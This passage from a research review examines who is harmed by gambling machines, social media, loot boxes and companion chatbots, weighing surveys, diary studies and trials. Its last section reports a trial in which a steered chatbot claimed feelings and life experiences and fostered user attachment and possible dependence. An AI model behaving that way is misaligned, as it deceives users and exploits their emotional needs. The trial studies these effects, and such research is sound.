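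The evidence is best for impulsivity, which predicts later gambling problems in young people and was the strongest background factor in the Alberta survey. The evidence for emotional vulnerability is more mixed. Distress and loneliness are common among machine players with gambling problems, but there was no sign in the Australian cohort that depression or anxiety came before the problems. The Alberta survey also measured motives, and gambling to escape added almost nothing once the model included how people gambled. This is only weak evidence that escape doesn't lead to harm, because a wish to escape would presumably cause harm by making people gamble more, which the model already took into account.

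It is harder to show that conditioning alone is enough to cause a gambling problem. Even among late starters, many had earlier difficulties. The American study of late-onset gamblers found them more impulsive and depressed than others their age, and more likely to have been maltreated as children. In another group of 40 older people recovering from severe gambling problems, only one had never had a psychiatric or personality disorder. Years of gambling may have caused some of those disorders, and people with severe problems aren't typical of everyone harmed by gambling. Still, people with no earlier vulnerability seem to be rare among the worst cases.

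People probably develop gambling problems by several routes, as in the model, but it is less clear that they fall into three types. Moreira and colleagues describe a study that followed 304 poker players, in which impulsivity predicted one course of gambling and depression predicted another. But the late-onset gamblers were both impulsive and depressed, so they would fit two categories. A screening test based on impulsivity would miss a lonely widower who began playing at 65.

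### When a drug causes the problem

Some medicines can bring on gambling disorder. Pramipexole and ropinirole, which doctors prescribe for Parkinson's disease and restless legs syndrome, imitate dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and learning from rewards. Prezzavento and colleagues describe these drugs as well-documented triggers of gambling disorder and other failures of impulse control in older adults. The gambling typically begins or escalates after treatment starts, and it often subsides when a doctor lowers the dose or stops the drug.

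This is better evidence of cause than a survey can give, because the patient's upbringing and past stay the same while the brain chemistry changes. People who take the same drugs for restless legs develop the same problem, so the damage Parkinson's disease does to the dopamine system can't be the whole explanation. Biology can therefore create a vulnerability in someone who had shown none. But most patients who take these drugs never develop a gambling disorder, so some of those who do may already have had a hidden predisposition, and all of them also needed somewhere to gamble.

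### Why 15.8% is not a measure of harm

Gambling disorder could affect 15.8% of adults and 26.4% of adolescents who use online casino or slot products, according to *Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling* (2024), a University of New South Wales announcement of an international expert report.

The underlying analysis, *The prevalence of gambling and problematic gambling* (Tran, Wardle and colleagues, 2024), pooled 366 samples from 67 countries and territories. For adults, the plausible range is 10.7% to 21.6%. For adolescents, the rates for particular games rest on only five samples. Most of the surveys used questionnaires, so the figures describe people who scored above a cutoff, not people with a diagnosis. By the same measures, 8% to 9% of adults who played gambling machines had a gambling problem, compared with 2.8% of all adult gamblers and 2.0% of adults who bought lottery or raffle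 tickets.

About one in six adults who play online slots has a gambling problem, but the games probably caused only some of these problems, because people who already have a gambling problem also seek them out. Suppose that 28 of 1,000 gamblers have a problem that began with another form of gambling. When a new online slot game launches, 16 of the 28 try it, along with 84 of the other 972. Now 16% of its players have a gambling problem, although the game hasn't harmed anyone yet. The figure would also be 16% if 100 people without a gambling problem had started playing and 16 had developed one. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish these cases.

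The figure can also miss harm because the surveys counted only people who had played in the past twelve months. They left out anyone who lost everything and stopped two years ago. To measure the game's effect, researchers would have to follow new players from before their first bet and compare them with similar people who never started.

### The person or the game?

Problem gamblers tend to play many games, so almost any game can look dangerous until researchers account for the others. In *The Gambling Consumption Mediation Model (GCMM)*, Brosowski, Olason and colleagues (2020) tried to separate these effects using surveys of 4,422 Icelanders who had gambled in the past year. For each of 15 games, they estimated how much of its link with gambling problems was explained by players' demographic profile, the number of games they played, and how often and how heavily they gambled on that game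 and on others. The number of games played was the main factor in this link for most sports betting, whereas for gambling machines it was how often people played them.

After Brosowski and colleagues had allowed for all of these, machine players had slightly fewer problems than other gamblers. The machines may still be to blame, since a game that is hard to leave could cause harm by getting people to play often. Or people with problems may play more often for other reasons. Only 55 of the Icelanders scored at moderate risk or above, so the estimates depend heavily on a few people. But in this kind of analysis, machines have remained linked to problems more consistently than most games. Brosowski and colleagues cite a British survey in which, of 15 games, only virtual gaming machines still predicted problems after the researchers allowed for how many games people played.

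In the available data, what people play and how often they play it predict gambling problems better than who they are. Playing machines multiplies the odds of a gambling problem by about seven, compared with three or four for depression, anxiety or a relative with a gambling problem, and about two for being young or male. In Alberta, 17 background characteristics together explained 23% of the variation in harm among regular gamblers, while gambling habits, beliefs and motives explained 36%. Some of those habits, such as borrowing on a credit card to gamble, are close to being harms themselves, which inflates the 36%. The two shares also overlap, because impulsive people gambled more often on machines and similar games, so no one can say what percentage of the harm is due to the person rather than the game.

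## Who is harmed by social media?

Researchers still disagree about whether social media does much harm at all. With gambling machines, they mainly argue about who loses too much, because almost everyone who plays for long loses money. Teenagers who spend more time on social media tend to be slightly more anxious, depressed or dissatisfied with life. *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed* (Cotton and Gleeson, 2026) calls the link weak. *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction* (Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski, 2019) describes the effects as "small at best" and finds that they ran in both directions.

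A small average effect can result from very different patterns of harm. Suppose quitting social media would raise well-being by an average of 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average). Everyone might gain 0.05, which is too little for most people to notice. Or one person in ten might gain 0.5, a large improvement, while the other nine gain nothing.

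### Different effects on different people

The communication researchers Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter proposed the *differential susceptibility model* to explain why the same media might help one person and hurt another. In this model, susceptibility depends on a person's disposition (such as a tendency to compare oneself with others), stage of development and social surroundings. Some of these factors last for years, while others change within weeks. *Changing or stable* (Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a teenager who enjoys social media during a romance and feels worse for using it after the breakup. The same factors can also affect how much people use social media, so a lonely teenager might both scroll for longer and suffer more from each hour.

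To test this, researchers need a separate estimate for each person. In simplified form, they assume that

$$\text{well-being}_{it}=a_i+b_i\times\text{use}_{it}+e_{it}$$

where $a_i$ is person $i$'s usual well-being, $b_i$ is how much it changes with that person's social media use, and $e_{it}$ is everything else that affects it at time $t$. An ordinary survey can only estimate an average effect. If people fill in a short diary several times a day, researchers can estimate $b_i$ for each of them.

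*The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues, 2020) tracked how teenagers felt using diary entries they made six times a day for a week. After passive use (reading and scrolling without posting), 46% tended to feel better, 10% worse and 44% no different.

The 10% may not be a stable vulnerable group, because membership in such groups doesn't seem to last. Pouwels and colleagues asked 297 Dutch adolescents, aged 14 on average, to keep diaries for three weeks in late 2019 and again in June 2020. The correlation between social media's effect on a person's well-being in the first study and in the second was only 0.11. Between the two studies, 51% moved between the negative, neutral and positive groups, and only 3% were in the negative group both times. If the effects followed a bell curve with the reported averages and spreads,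 about 3% would have landed there twice by chance.

This doesn't prove that lasting vulnerability is rare. The first COVID-19 lockdown came between the two studies, the questions about social media changed slightly, and three weeks of diaries give only a rough estimate of the effect on any one person. Effects on self-esteem were somewhat more stable, with a correlation of 0.25 and 9% in the negative group both times. Still, knowing which teenagers were vulnerable in November would have helped little in predicting who would be vulnerable in June.

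A newer study, *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (2026), had a much bleaker result. It analyzed 44,211 daily diaries from 479 adolescents over 100 days. For 60% of them, social media had negative effects on well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends, and for another 13.6% it helped in some respects and hurt in others. TikTok, YouTube and Instagram had negative effects, while Snapchat and WhatsApp had positive effects or none. The choice of apps may explain part of the gap between the studies, since Pouwels and colleagues asked only about Instagram, Snapchat and WhatsApp. But diaries can't establish that the apps caused the harm, because a bad day may also lead a teenager to watch more TikTok.

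### Sensitive ages

*Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (Orben, Przybylski and colleagues, 2022) looked for ages at which social media use matters more for life satisfaction. It used up to seven annual surveys from each of 17,409 British people aged 10 to 21, and compared each person with their own usual level. For example, it tested whether a girl who used social media more than was normal for her at 12 was less satisfied with life than was normal for her at 13.

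Higher social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 to 15, and both sexes at 19. There was no clear effect at other ages. The effect may appear earlier in girls because they reach puberty earlier, and it may reappear at 19 because many people have recently left home or school. These explanations are guesses, because the study had data on age but not on puberty or house moves.

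The effects were small. Even at the most sensitive ages, one standard deviation of extra use predicted a drop of only about 0.13 standard deviations. The ages at which the windows start and end are also uncertain. For girls, the estimated effect was −0.08 at 13, which was statistically significant, and −0.04 at 14, which was not, but the margins of error overlap heavily. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The team estimated 22 effects, one for each sex at each age from 10 to 20, and seven were significant, while chance alone would produce about one.

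When people were less satisfied with life than usual, they also tended to use social media slightly more a year later, whatever their age or sex.

### Teenagers who are already anxious or depressed

Most studies measure mental health with short questionnaires given to mostly healthy teenagers. *Social media use in adolescents with and without mental health conditions* (Fassi, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025) instead used a 2017 survey of 3,340 people aged 11 to 19 in England. Clinical raters had judged whether each person met the criteria for a mental health condition, and about 16% did.

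Adolescents with anxiety, depression or a related condition spent more time on social media than those without one, by 0.62 standard deviations, so the average one used it more than about 73% of those without a condition did. They also compared themselves with others more (0.54 standard deviations), more often stayed on longer than they meant to (0.43), and felt that likes and comments affected their mood more (0.38). They were less happy with the number of friends they had online (−0.45).

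Adolescents with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or a conduct disorder spent somewhat more time on social media (0.31), but their control over that time was not clearly worse (0.19). Fassi and colleagues had predicted poor control in adolescents with these impulsive conditions, but not in those with anxiety or depression. The finding also differs from the gambling research, in which impulsivity was the strongest background factor. But the impulsive group had only 104 people, so the estimates are imprecise.

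Nor does the survey show whether depression leads teenagers to compare themselves with others or the comparisons deepen the depression.

### Compulsive use or hours?

Several recent studies suggest that losing control over social media use is a better warning sign than time spent on it. Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health*, followed 4,285 American children for four years from an average age of 10. They grouped the children by how their reported compulsive use changed over time. Compared with children whose compulsive use of social media stayed low, those whose compulsive use rose had 2.14 times the risk of suicidal behavior, and those with the highest levels had 2.39 times the risk. Total screen time at the start of the study was unrelated to suicidal behavior.

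Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Addictive Use of Social Media, Not Total Time* adds that about 40% of the children had high or rising compulsive use of social media, and about 5% of the children overall showed suicidal behavior in the fourth year. Together, these figures imply a risk of roughly 3% for children with low compulsive use and 7% for those with high or rising use. The difference is serious, but more than nine in ten compulsive users showed no suicidal behavior.

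The comparison with screen time is somewhat unfair because the researchers measured screen time at about age 10 but compulsive use two to four years later, much closer to the suicidal behavior. Children in the same cohort averaged seven minutes of social media a day at the start and 73 minutes three years later, according to UCSF (2025), whose researchers analyzed the data. Screen time at age 10 is therefore a poor guide to a child's social media use at 13. Some of the compulsive-use items also overlap with distress, since a child who agrees with "I play video games so I can forget about my problems" is also reporting problems.

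Time spent on social media did predict depressive symptoms when researchers measured it each year. Psychiatric News (2025) describes an analysis of the same cohort by Jason Nagata and colleagues. Children who used social media more than usual one or two years into the study had more depressive symptoms the following year, but more depressive symptoms did not predict more use.

Nagata's team has since followed 11,279 members of the cohort through five annual surveys, this time measuring compulsive use. *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in mid-adolescence, especially in girls, rises in compulsive use predicted later depressive symptoms, and rises in depressive symptoms predicted later compulsive use. There was no such cycle for anxiety. HealthDay (2026) reports that in another analysis of the cohort, ADHD symptoms tended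 to increase after years of unusually compulsive use, particularly in boys.

Ordinary social media activity seems to matter less. *Social media behaviors and symptoms of anxiety and depression* used clinical interviews with children every two years from age 10 to 16, and found that how often they posted, liked or commented did not predict later depression or anxiety.

Comparing children with their own usual level rules out stable differences between them, such as temperament or genes, as explanations, but it doesn't rule out events. For example, if classmates start bullying a girl one year, she may become depressed and also check her phone compulsively.

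### Friends, family and money

Some researchers have predicted that social media helps teenagers with few or poor friendships most, because they can make up online for what they lack in person. Others have predicted that it hurts them most, because they use it to avoid their problems. Pouwels and colleagues found some support for the first prediction. Teenagers who began with lower well-being, lower self-esteem or less close friendships later experienced more positive effects than their peers. Lockdown may explain this, since it spared these teenagers stressful meetings in person. Who a person follows may also matter. In a 2021 experiment with students, following real-life friends was associated with less loneliness, and following strangers was associated with more depression.

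It is less clear how much family support or poverty changes the effect. Nagata's team found that the link between time on social media and depressive symptoms remained after they adjusted for family conflict and parental monitoring, and Orben's team accounted for household income and neighborhood deprivation. These adjustments make it less likely that family or money troubles explain the whole link, but they don't show whether social media affects children from poor or unhappy homes more than others. Questionnaires on compulsive use often include questions about family conflict, so those questions partly account for any association with poor family relationships.

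Social media may both help and harm young people from minorities more than other young people. They can use it to find people with similar backgrounds who don't live nearby, but they may also face more abuse.

### How much use do people want to avoid?

Someone who spends three hours a day on social media may simply enjoy it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, tried to separate the use people want from the use they would rather avoid. In 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and tracked their phone use with an app.

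Researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, this group was still using social media 12 minutes a day less than the others, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Another randomly chosen group could set daily limits on their own use, which an app then enforced. This feature was optional, but 89% used it, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, people were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which someone who fully controlled their own use would have no reason to do.

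Allcott and colleagues used these results and an economic model to estimate that poor self-control, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The amount was under ten minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. That 13% therefore accounted for at least 27% of all such use. The results were similar for participants under 30, so youth was not a good predictor of who had the problem in this adult sample.

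Features that people value and features that exploit poor self-control can both increase time spent on social media. To tell them apart, Allcott and colleagues suggest asking whether users would choose a feature in advance. But unwanted use isn't necessarily very harmful. Allcott and colleagues valued the loss from it at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, and they note that social media can still benefit people who use it more than they would like.

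### What happens when people cut back?

Randomized trials can separate the effect of social media from any tendency of unhappy people to use it more. Allcott and colleagues report the effects on overall well-being in three of their experiments:

| What participants did | For how long | Gain in well-being (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivated Facebook | 4 weeks | 0.09 |
| Deactivated Facebook or Instagram | 5 extra weeks | about 0.05 |
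| Cut their use for payment | 3 weeks | 0.09 |
| Set their own limits | up to 6 weeks | 0.04 (could be chance) |

These gains are real but small. In the experiment with payments and limits, they came mostly from better concentration and less distraction, and neither depression nor anxiety changed significantly. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) pooled 32 studies and found a modest average improvement in well-being, but other reviews found an effect near zero.

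The best evidence that some people benefit more from limiting social media comes from students who were already depressed. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2018 trial by Melissa Hunt and colleagues that capped Facebook, Snapchat and Instagram at ten minutes each per day. Depression fell among students who had started with high scores, and two later trials with looser limits found the same. *Limiting Social Media Use Decreases Depression, Anxiety, and Fear of Missing Out* (2025) reports similar benefits in a trial of 220 young people, but all of them were distressed, so the trial can't show that distressed people benefit more than others.

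Trials without a comparison group are less convincing. HealthDay reports that a one-week break from social media helped participants with the most severe depression most, but participants had volunteered for the break, and people who feel unusually bad one week often feel better the next even without one.

In 2026, Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues published four experiments that found no benefit from asking young adults to limit their social media use. The participants averaged nearly three hours a day and were asked to keep to 30 minutes, or to 60 minutes in the last experiment. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being*, only 10% of those with the 30-minute limit stayed within it for one week. In the last experiment, more than half never met the target, despite daily reminders. Dolan reports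 that in the first three experiments, people with a limit cut their use by only about 12 to 29 minutes a day. The results are good evidence that telling people to cut back doesn't improve their well-being, but we can't learn much from them about what a larger cut would do. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, payment produced a larger cut of 56 minutes a day.

### Does social media cause the harm?

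The psychologist Christopher Ferguson is one of the best-known doubters that social media causes much harm. In *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health* (Ferguson, 2026), he argues that time on social media has "basically zero" value in predicting young people's mental health once researchers account for neuroticism, family and school. If social media were a major cause of depression, he would expect the link to remain after these adjustments and people to recover when they cut back, but neither happens reliably. Pointing to a few people who suffer a lot doesn't settle the question, because researchers who examine enough subgroups will find some that look vulnerable by chance. The diary study in which individual effects barely persisted for six months supports this doubt.

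There are good replies to parts of this argument. Neuroticism is partly a tendency to feel anxious and low, so if social media increases those feelings, adjusting for neuroticism will hide some of the harm. A trial in which people cut back only slightly can't rule out a benefit from cutting back a lot. *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* objects that Ferguson's earlier review of trials counted withdrawal effects as evidence against harm. Heavy users may feel worse when they first stop, as some people who think social media is harmful had predicted.

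Trials that take one person at a time off social media may also miss harm to whole groups. A teenager who quits while all her friends stay online loses touch with them, but she might be better off if everyone quit. Allcott and colleagues cite research in which users would have preferred that a platform did not exist, but kept using it for fear of missing out. They also cite evidence that Facebook's arrival at American colleges, which affected whole campuses, modestly worsened students' mental health.

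The evidence that social media does adults a small amount of harm on average is therefore fairly good, and the harm is probably larger for people who are already depressed. There is less support for the claim that it severely damages an identifiable minority. Allcott and colleagues describe a March 2026 case in which Los Angeles jurors found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million, but a verdict about one plaintiff doesn't show how common such harm is.

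Both sides lack good trials in the age group people worry about most, which governments such as Australia's have barred from the major platforms. All the studies that Burnell and colleagues combined involved college students or other adults. Born in Bradford's *The IRL trial* describes a British study of 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15, planned for autumn 2026, in which an app will limit social media use for some pupils but not others. The researchers will measure anxiety, sleep, bullying and time with friends. They will also look closely at pupils who were already anxious, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*.

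## Who overspends on loot boxes?

Unlike social media, which mainly takes up people's time, loot boxes cost them money. A loot box is a package of virtual items in a video game. Players buy it with real money, or with in-game currency that costs real money, and see what is inside only after opening it. The contents might be a better weapon or a "skin", which changes how a character looks. The items players want most are usually the rarest, and players often don't know the odds of getting them.

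Estimates of how many games contain loot boxes vary widely. *Better than industry self-regulation* contrasts the European age-rating body's figure of 2–3% of console and PC games with an academic estimate of 36% of the most-played games on Steam, a large PC game store. Both could be right if popular games are more likely to have loot boxes. González-Cabrera, Basterra-González and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,213 Spanish pupils aged 11 to 17 for *Loot box purchases and their relationship with internet gaming disorder* and found that 25% had bought a loot box in the previous year.

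### How a loot box resembles a gambling machine

Chance decides what a loot box contains, and the player can open another within seconds, much as on a gambling machine. Rewards that come after an unpredictable number of attempts are particularly good at keeping people playing, because the next attempt might bring one. Psychologists call this variable-ratio reinforcement. *Does the loot box open the door to addiction?*, a clinical case report, describes it as a major reason why a young man lost control of his gaming and spent heavily on loot boxes.

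Chance also makes it impossible to know what a particular item will cost. Suppose a box costs $2 and has a 1% chance of containing the item a player wants. The chance of still not having it after $n$ boxes is

$$0.99^n$$

Half of the players who keep buying until they get the item will have it within 69 boxes, for $138. But 37% still won't have it after 100 boxes, and one in 20 will need about 300, which cost $600. Unless the game guarantees the item after a certain number of boxes, bad luck will make some of these players spend far more than others who wanted it just as much.

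The main difference between loot boxes and gambling machines is that the machines pay out money, while many loot box items have no value outside the game. But in some games, players can sell what they win. Science Media Centre España (2025) describes a secondary market in skins, where a lucky box can bring a profit. *Loot box consumption by adolescents pre- and post- pandemic lockdown* cites a survey of Danish gamers aged 12 to 16, of whom about 20% had bought a loot box and 11% had sold items. At-risk and problem gambling were more common among those who bought or sold than among those who had only earned boxes by playing. Paying and trading therefore seem more closely linked to gambling problems than opening boxes is.

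### How strong is the link with problem gambling?

The first large survey, *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2018), found that among 7,422 gamers, those with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. Gambling severity accounted for about 5% of the variation in loot box spending (η² = 0.054), but less than half a percent of the variation in spending on other in-game purchases (η² = 0.004). A general tendency to spend money in games would not explain this gap.

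The participants had chosen to take part in a study of loot boxes, which might have attracted people with strong feelings about them. Zendle and Cairns (2019), in *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, therefore surveyed 1,172 gamers who did not know what the study was about, and found almost the same effect (0.051). Later reviews also found this link. Garea, Drummond and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analysis of the relationship between problem gambling, excessive gaming and loot box spending*, pooled 15 studies and found an average correlation of 0.26. *Loot boxes, problem gambling and problem video gaming* reported a correlation of 0.27, with a positive link in 12 of 13 publications.

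A correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation, but the difference between buyers and other people can still be large. The review *Loot box engagement* describes a survey of 3,549 British people aged 16 to 24. About 12% had spent their own money on loot boxes in the past year. Most of these buyers were not problem gamblers, but 16.9% were, compared with 3.7% of the whole sample. That implies a rate of about 2% among everyone else.

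Some of the link may come from the questionnaires. Gamers asked whether they bet more than they can afford may think of loot boxes when they answer, and there is some evidence that this happens. Loot box spending would then look like a sign of casino or betting problems, even in people who have never been to a casino or placed a bet.

The link may be stronger in adolescents. *Adolescents and loot boxes* (Zendle, Meyer and Over, 2019) surveyed 1,155 people aged 16 to 18 and found an effect size of 0.120, more than twice the figure in either adult survey. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. But this compares separate surveys, and the adolescent survey did not include children under 16.

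### Which risk factors hold up together?

The most thorough study of who overspends used a survey of British adults in March 2021. Close, Spicer and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 1*, compared 1,495 people who bought loot boxes with 1,223 who bought only game items they could choose. They recorded monthly spending and also "risky" use, which they measured by agreement with statements such as "once I open a loot box, I often feel compelled to open another". Spicer, Close and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 2*, then entered ten characteristics into one statistical model. Among people who bought loot boxes, the results were:

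| Characteristic | Predicts riskier use, tested alone | Predicts riskier use, tested together | Predicts higher spending, tested together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem gaming | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Becoming absorbed in games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gambling-related beliefs | Yes | Yes | Borderline |
| Problem gambling | Yes | No | Yes |
| Youth | Yes | Yes | No |
| Male sex | No | No (women scored higher) | Yes |
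| Impulsivity | Yes | No | No (spent less) |
| Psychological distress | Yes | No | No |
| Low well-being | Yes | No | No |
| Income | No | No | No |

Problem gaming was among the most consistent predictors of risky loot box use, partly because people who can't stop playing see more loot boxes, and partly because the questionnaires on gaming and on risky loot box use have similar wording. Gambling-related beliefs, such as the idea that a win is due after a run of losses, were also consistent predictors. They largely explain why problem gambling stopped predicting risky use. But the beliefs questionnaire includes feeling unable to stop gambling, which is close to a gambling problem, so the result doesn't show that gambling problems are irrelevant.

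Impulsivity was the strongest background factor for gambling harm in Alberta, but here it no longer predicted overspending once the model included problem gaming. It may still matter if impulsive people overspend because they first lose control of their gaming. A single score may also hide differences between kinds of impulsivity. Spicer and colleagues cite a study in which loot box buying was associated with seeking thrills and acting rashly in a good mood, but not with failing to plan or acting rashly when upset.

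The evidence on distress is mixed. In Spicer and colleagues' model, people with more distress and people with higher well-being were both more likely to buy loot boxes, but neither group of buyers spent more. *The relationship between problem gambling, excessive gaming, psychological distress and spending* (Drummond, Sauer and colleagues, 2020) linked higher loot box spending to both good and bad moods in a survey of 1,049 people in three countries. *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing* (Etchells, Morgan and Quintana, 2022) found no link between spending and wellbeing. However, *Loot box purchasing and indebtedness* (Sirola, Nyrhinen and colleagues, 2023) found that, among 2,022 adults who already gambled, lonelier people bought more. People can buy loot boxes as a treat as well as an escape, which may be why average mood predicts spending so poorly.

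People's reasons for buying are more informative. In Close and colleagues' survey, risky use was most strongly correlated with buying for distraction or out of compulsion (0.45), followed by fun (0.35), fear of missing out (0.32), social pressure (0.30) and hopes of resale (0.24). The first correlation is somewhat circular, because feeling compelled to buy is also part of the definition of risky use. Spending was about as closely related to buying for fun (0.24) as to distraction and compulsion (0.21), and less closely to social pressure (0.14). Friends may still influence spending in ways players don't recognize as pressure, since other research has found that players spend more when their peers buy often. Spicer and colleagues left motives out of their model because they overlap so much with loot box use, so the model can't show whether motives would still have mattered alongside the other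 factors. The survey also didn't measure attention disorders.

Young adults in the survey spent a larger share of their income than older adults, but not more money. *Heavy spenders in digital games* (Meschik, Hammer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,308 Austrian pupils aged 10 to 19 about all in-game purchases, including loot boxes. Among the 818 who had spent anything in the past year, average spending rose from €104 at ages 10 to 12 to €216 at 15 and 16, then fell slightly. About a tenth were heavy spenders, who had spent €400 or more. Boys had twice the odds of being in this group, and 14% of the group screened positive for gaming disorder, compared with 4% of lighter spenders. Family wealth made no clear difference. Together, these characteristics explained little of who was a heavy spender.

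### Do loot boxes lead to gambling, or gamblers to loot boxes?

People who already gamble may like the familiar thrill of loot boxes. Alternatively, loot boxes may get people used to paying for a chance at a prize, so that betting seems normal. Players report moving between loot boxes and gambling. In *Loot boxes and problem gambling*, Fullwood, Spicer and colleagues (2022) found that players most often attributed this to seeking sensation, coming to see gambling as normal, and both activities being addictive. But people are not very good at knowing what caused their own habits, so following them over time gives better evidence.

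*The gamblers of the future?* (Brooks and Clark, 2022) followed gamers aged 18 to 26 for six months, starting with 415 who did not gamble and 221 who did. Among the non-gamblers, those who had spent more on loot boxes were more likely to start gambling and spent more on it. Spending on items that players could choose did not predict either outcome. There was also some evidence of the reverse link, since among people who did not use loot boxes at the start, those with more mistaken beliefs about gambling later spent more on them.

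*A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes* (Palmer, Brooks and Clark, 2025) repeated the study in British Columbia but followed up only 54 non-gamblers, too few to settle much. Seven of them had started gambling. Loot box spending predicted how much they later gambled, but its link with starting to gamble could have been due to chance. When the researchers combined the new data with the earlier results, each doubling of loot box spending raised the odds of starting by 27%. At that rate, someone who spent $160 a year would have about 2.6 times the odds of someone who spent $10. Most of the support for that figure comes from the first study, so it is not independent confirmation. Also, 35 of the 83 "non-gamblers" at the start had gambled before, so some of those who "started" may have been returning to it.

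Results for adolescents are similar. In González-Cabrera and colleagues' survey, pupils who had bought loot boxes were 2.3 times as likely as others to report online gambling six months later (2.0 times for boys and 3.6 for girls). But the buyers had been 2.9 times as likely to report it at the start, and the comparison included pupils who already gambled. It therefore shows that the two habits persist together, not that one leads to the other. For girls, buying loot boxes also predicted an online gambling disorder, with a relative risk of 10.7, but only nine girls had the disorder at follow-up, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 49.

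Belgian researchers reported in 2025 that teenagers who used gambling-like features in games were more likely to gamble with real money a year later. Taylor & Francis, the study's publisher, says the team questioned more than 2,000 young gamers twice, while an expert quoted by Science Media Centre España says just over 500 were followed for the year. Loot boxes are only one of these features. In an earlier survey by Grosemans, De Cock and colleagues (2024), teenagers who spun prize wheels, watched gambling streams or spent money in casino-style games were also more likely to gamble.

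*Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder*, a 2025 review, reports that all five studies that followed adolescents over time found that gambling-like features or gambling advertisements predicted later gambling problems. Of four such studies of adults, two found a link between gaming and later gambling. Two studies in the review tested both directions and found significant results only for the path from gaming to gambling. Few researchers have tested the path from gambling to gaming, but Brooks and Clark's results on gambling beliefs are a reason not to dismiss it.

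Even a consistent order of events would be weak evidence that loot boxes cause gambling. Children can buy loot boxes years before they can legally bet, so someone who likes games of chance will usually buy loot boxes first and gamble later, even if the boxes have no effect. Comparing loot boxes with ordinary purchases helps to rule out a general readiness to spend as the explanation, but not a liking for games of chance. Other shared causes are less of a worry, because a 2022 study of more than 1,600 Canadian adults, described by Taylor & Francis, still found the link after accounting for childhood neglect, depression and other known risk factors for gambling.

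Buying loot boxes is a reasonably good sign that a young person is more likely to gamble later, but it may not be the reason. It probably leads some young people to gamble and is only a sign of higher risk in others. A more convincing test would follow players of a game that removed its loot boxes and compare them with players of a similar game that kept them.

### The same feature, different customers

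Games offer loot boxes to every player, but people who are already at risk can be much more likely to buy them. The British survey of 16- to 24-year-olds implies that about 55% of problem gamblers had bought loot boxes, compared with about 10% of everyone else.

Who overspends depends on what the game sells. In Close and colleagues' survey, problem gambling was more closely related to spending on loot boxes than to spending on items players could choose, while problem gaming was similarly related to both. A company that replaced loot boxes with ordinary sales might therefore take less money from people with gambling problems but still rely on people who can't stop playing. To see this difference, the company has to check who pays for each feature, not just who pays for the game overall. A companion app that sells extra messages or a more affectionate character needs the same check, since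 its loneliest users might spend the most on them.

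## Which adults become dependent on chatbots?

In a large trial, a friendlier chatbot made ordinary adults more attached to it, which is the strongest evidence on why adults come to depend on chatbots. It is less clear which adults become most attached, though their reasons for using a chatbot seem to matter more than their personality or mental health. Loneliness has less support as an explanation than one might expect, partly because most studies survey people only once, so they don't show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

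### A month with a friendlier chatbot

The trial by Kirk and colleagues is the strongest study because it varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend people. The researchers trained a "steering vector" for Llama-3.1-70B, Meta's freely downloadable model. A steering vector is a set of numbers that, in this case, made the model warmer when added to its internal calculations and colder when subtracted. The trial used five settings, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). At the warm end, the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and behaved as if it cared about the friendship. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics, and gave half of them a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Of the 2,028 adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation. They talked for five to ten minutes every weekday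 for four weeks, and 91% of them finished.

People enjoyed the warm chatbots most at the start. After the first conversation, participants rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Their sadness averaged 6 points higher with the warm chatbots and also rose faster. Those who had talked to a warm chatbot were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future.

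Enjoyment and attachment both peaked at a warmth setting of about +0.5 and were lower at +1, perhaps because people are put off when a machine claims to have lived a human life. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models on the same kind of behavior and estimated that the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28. Ordinary assistants may therefore already be fairly close to the setting that produced the most attachment.

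The team then checked whether individuals became more attached to the chatbot while liking it less. For 23% of participants, sadness at the end of the week rose over the month while enjoyment fell, which the team reads as a possible early sign of dependence. The number needed to harm was 23 for a warm chatbot alone. It was 11 for people who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one, which implies that the share showing this pattern rose from roughly 18% to 27%.

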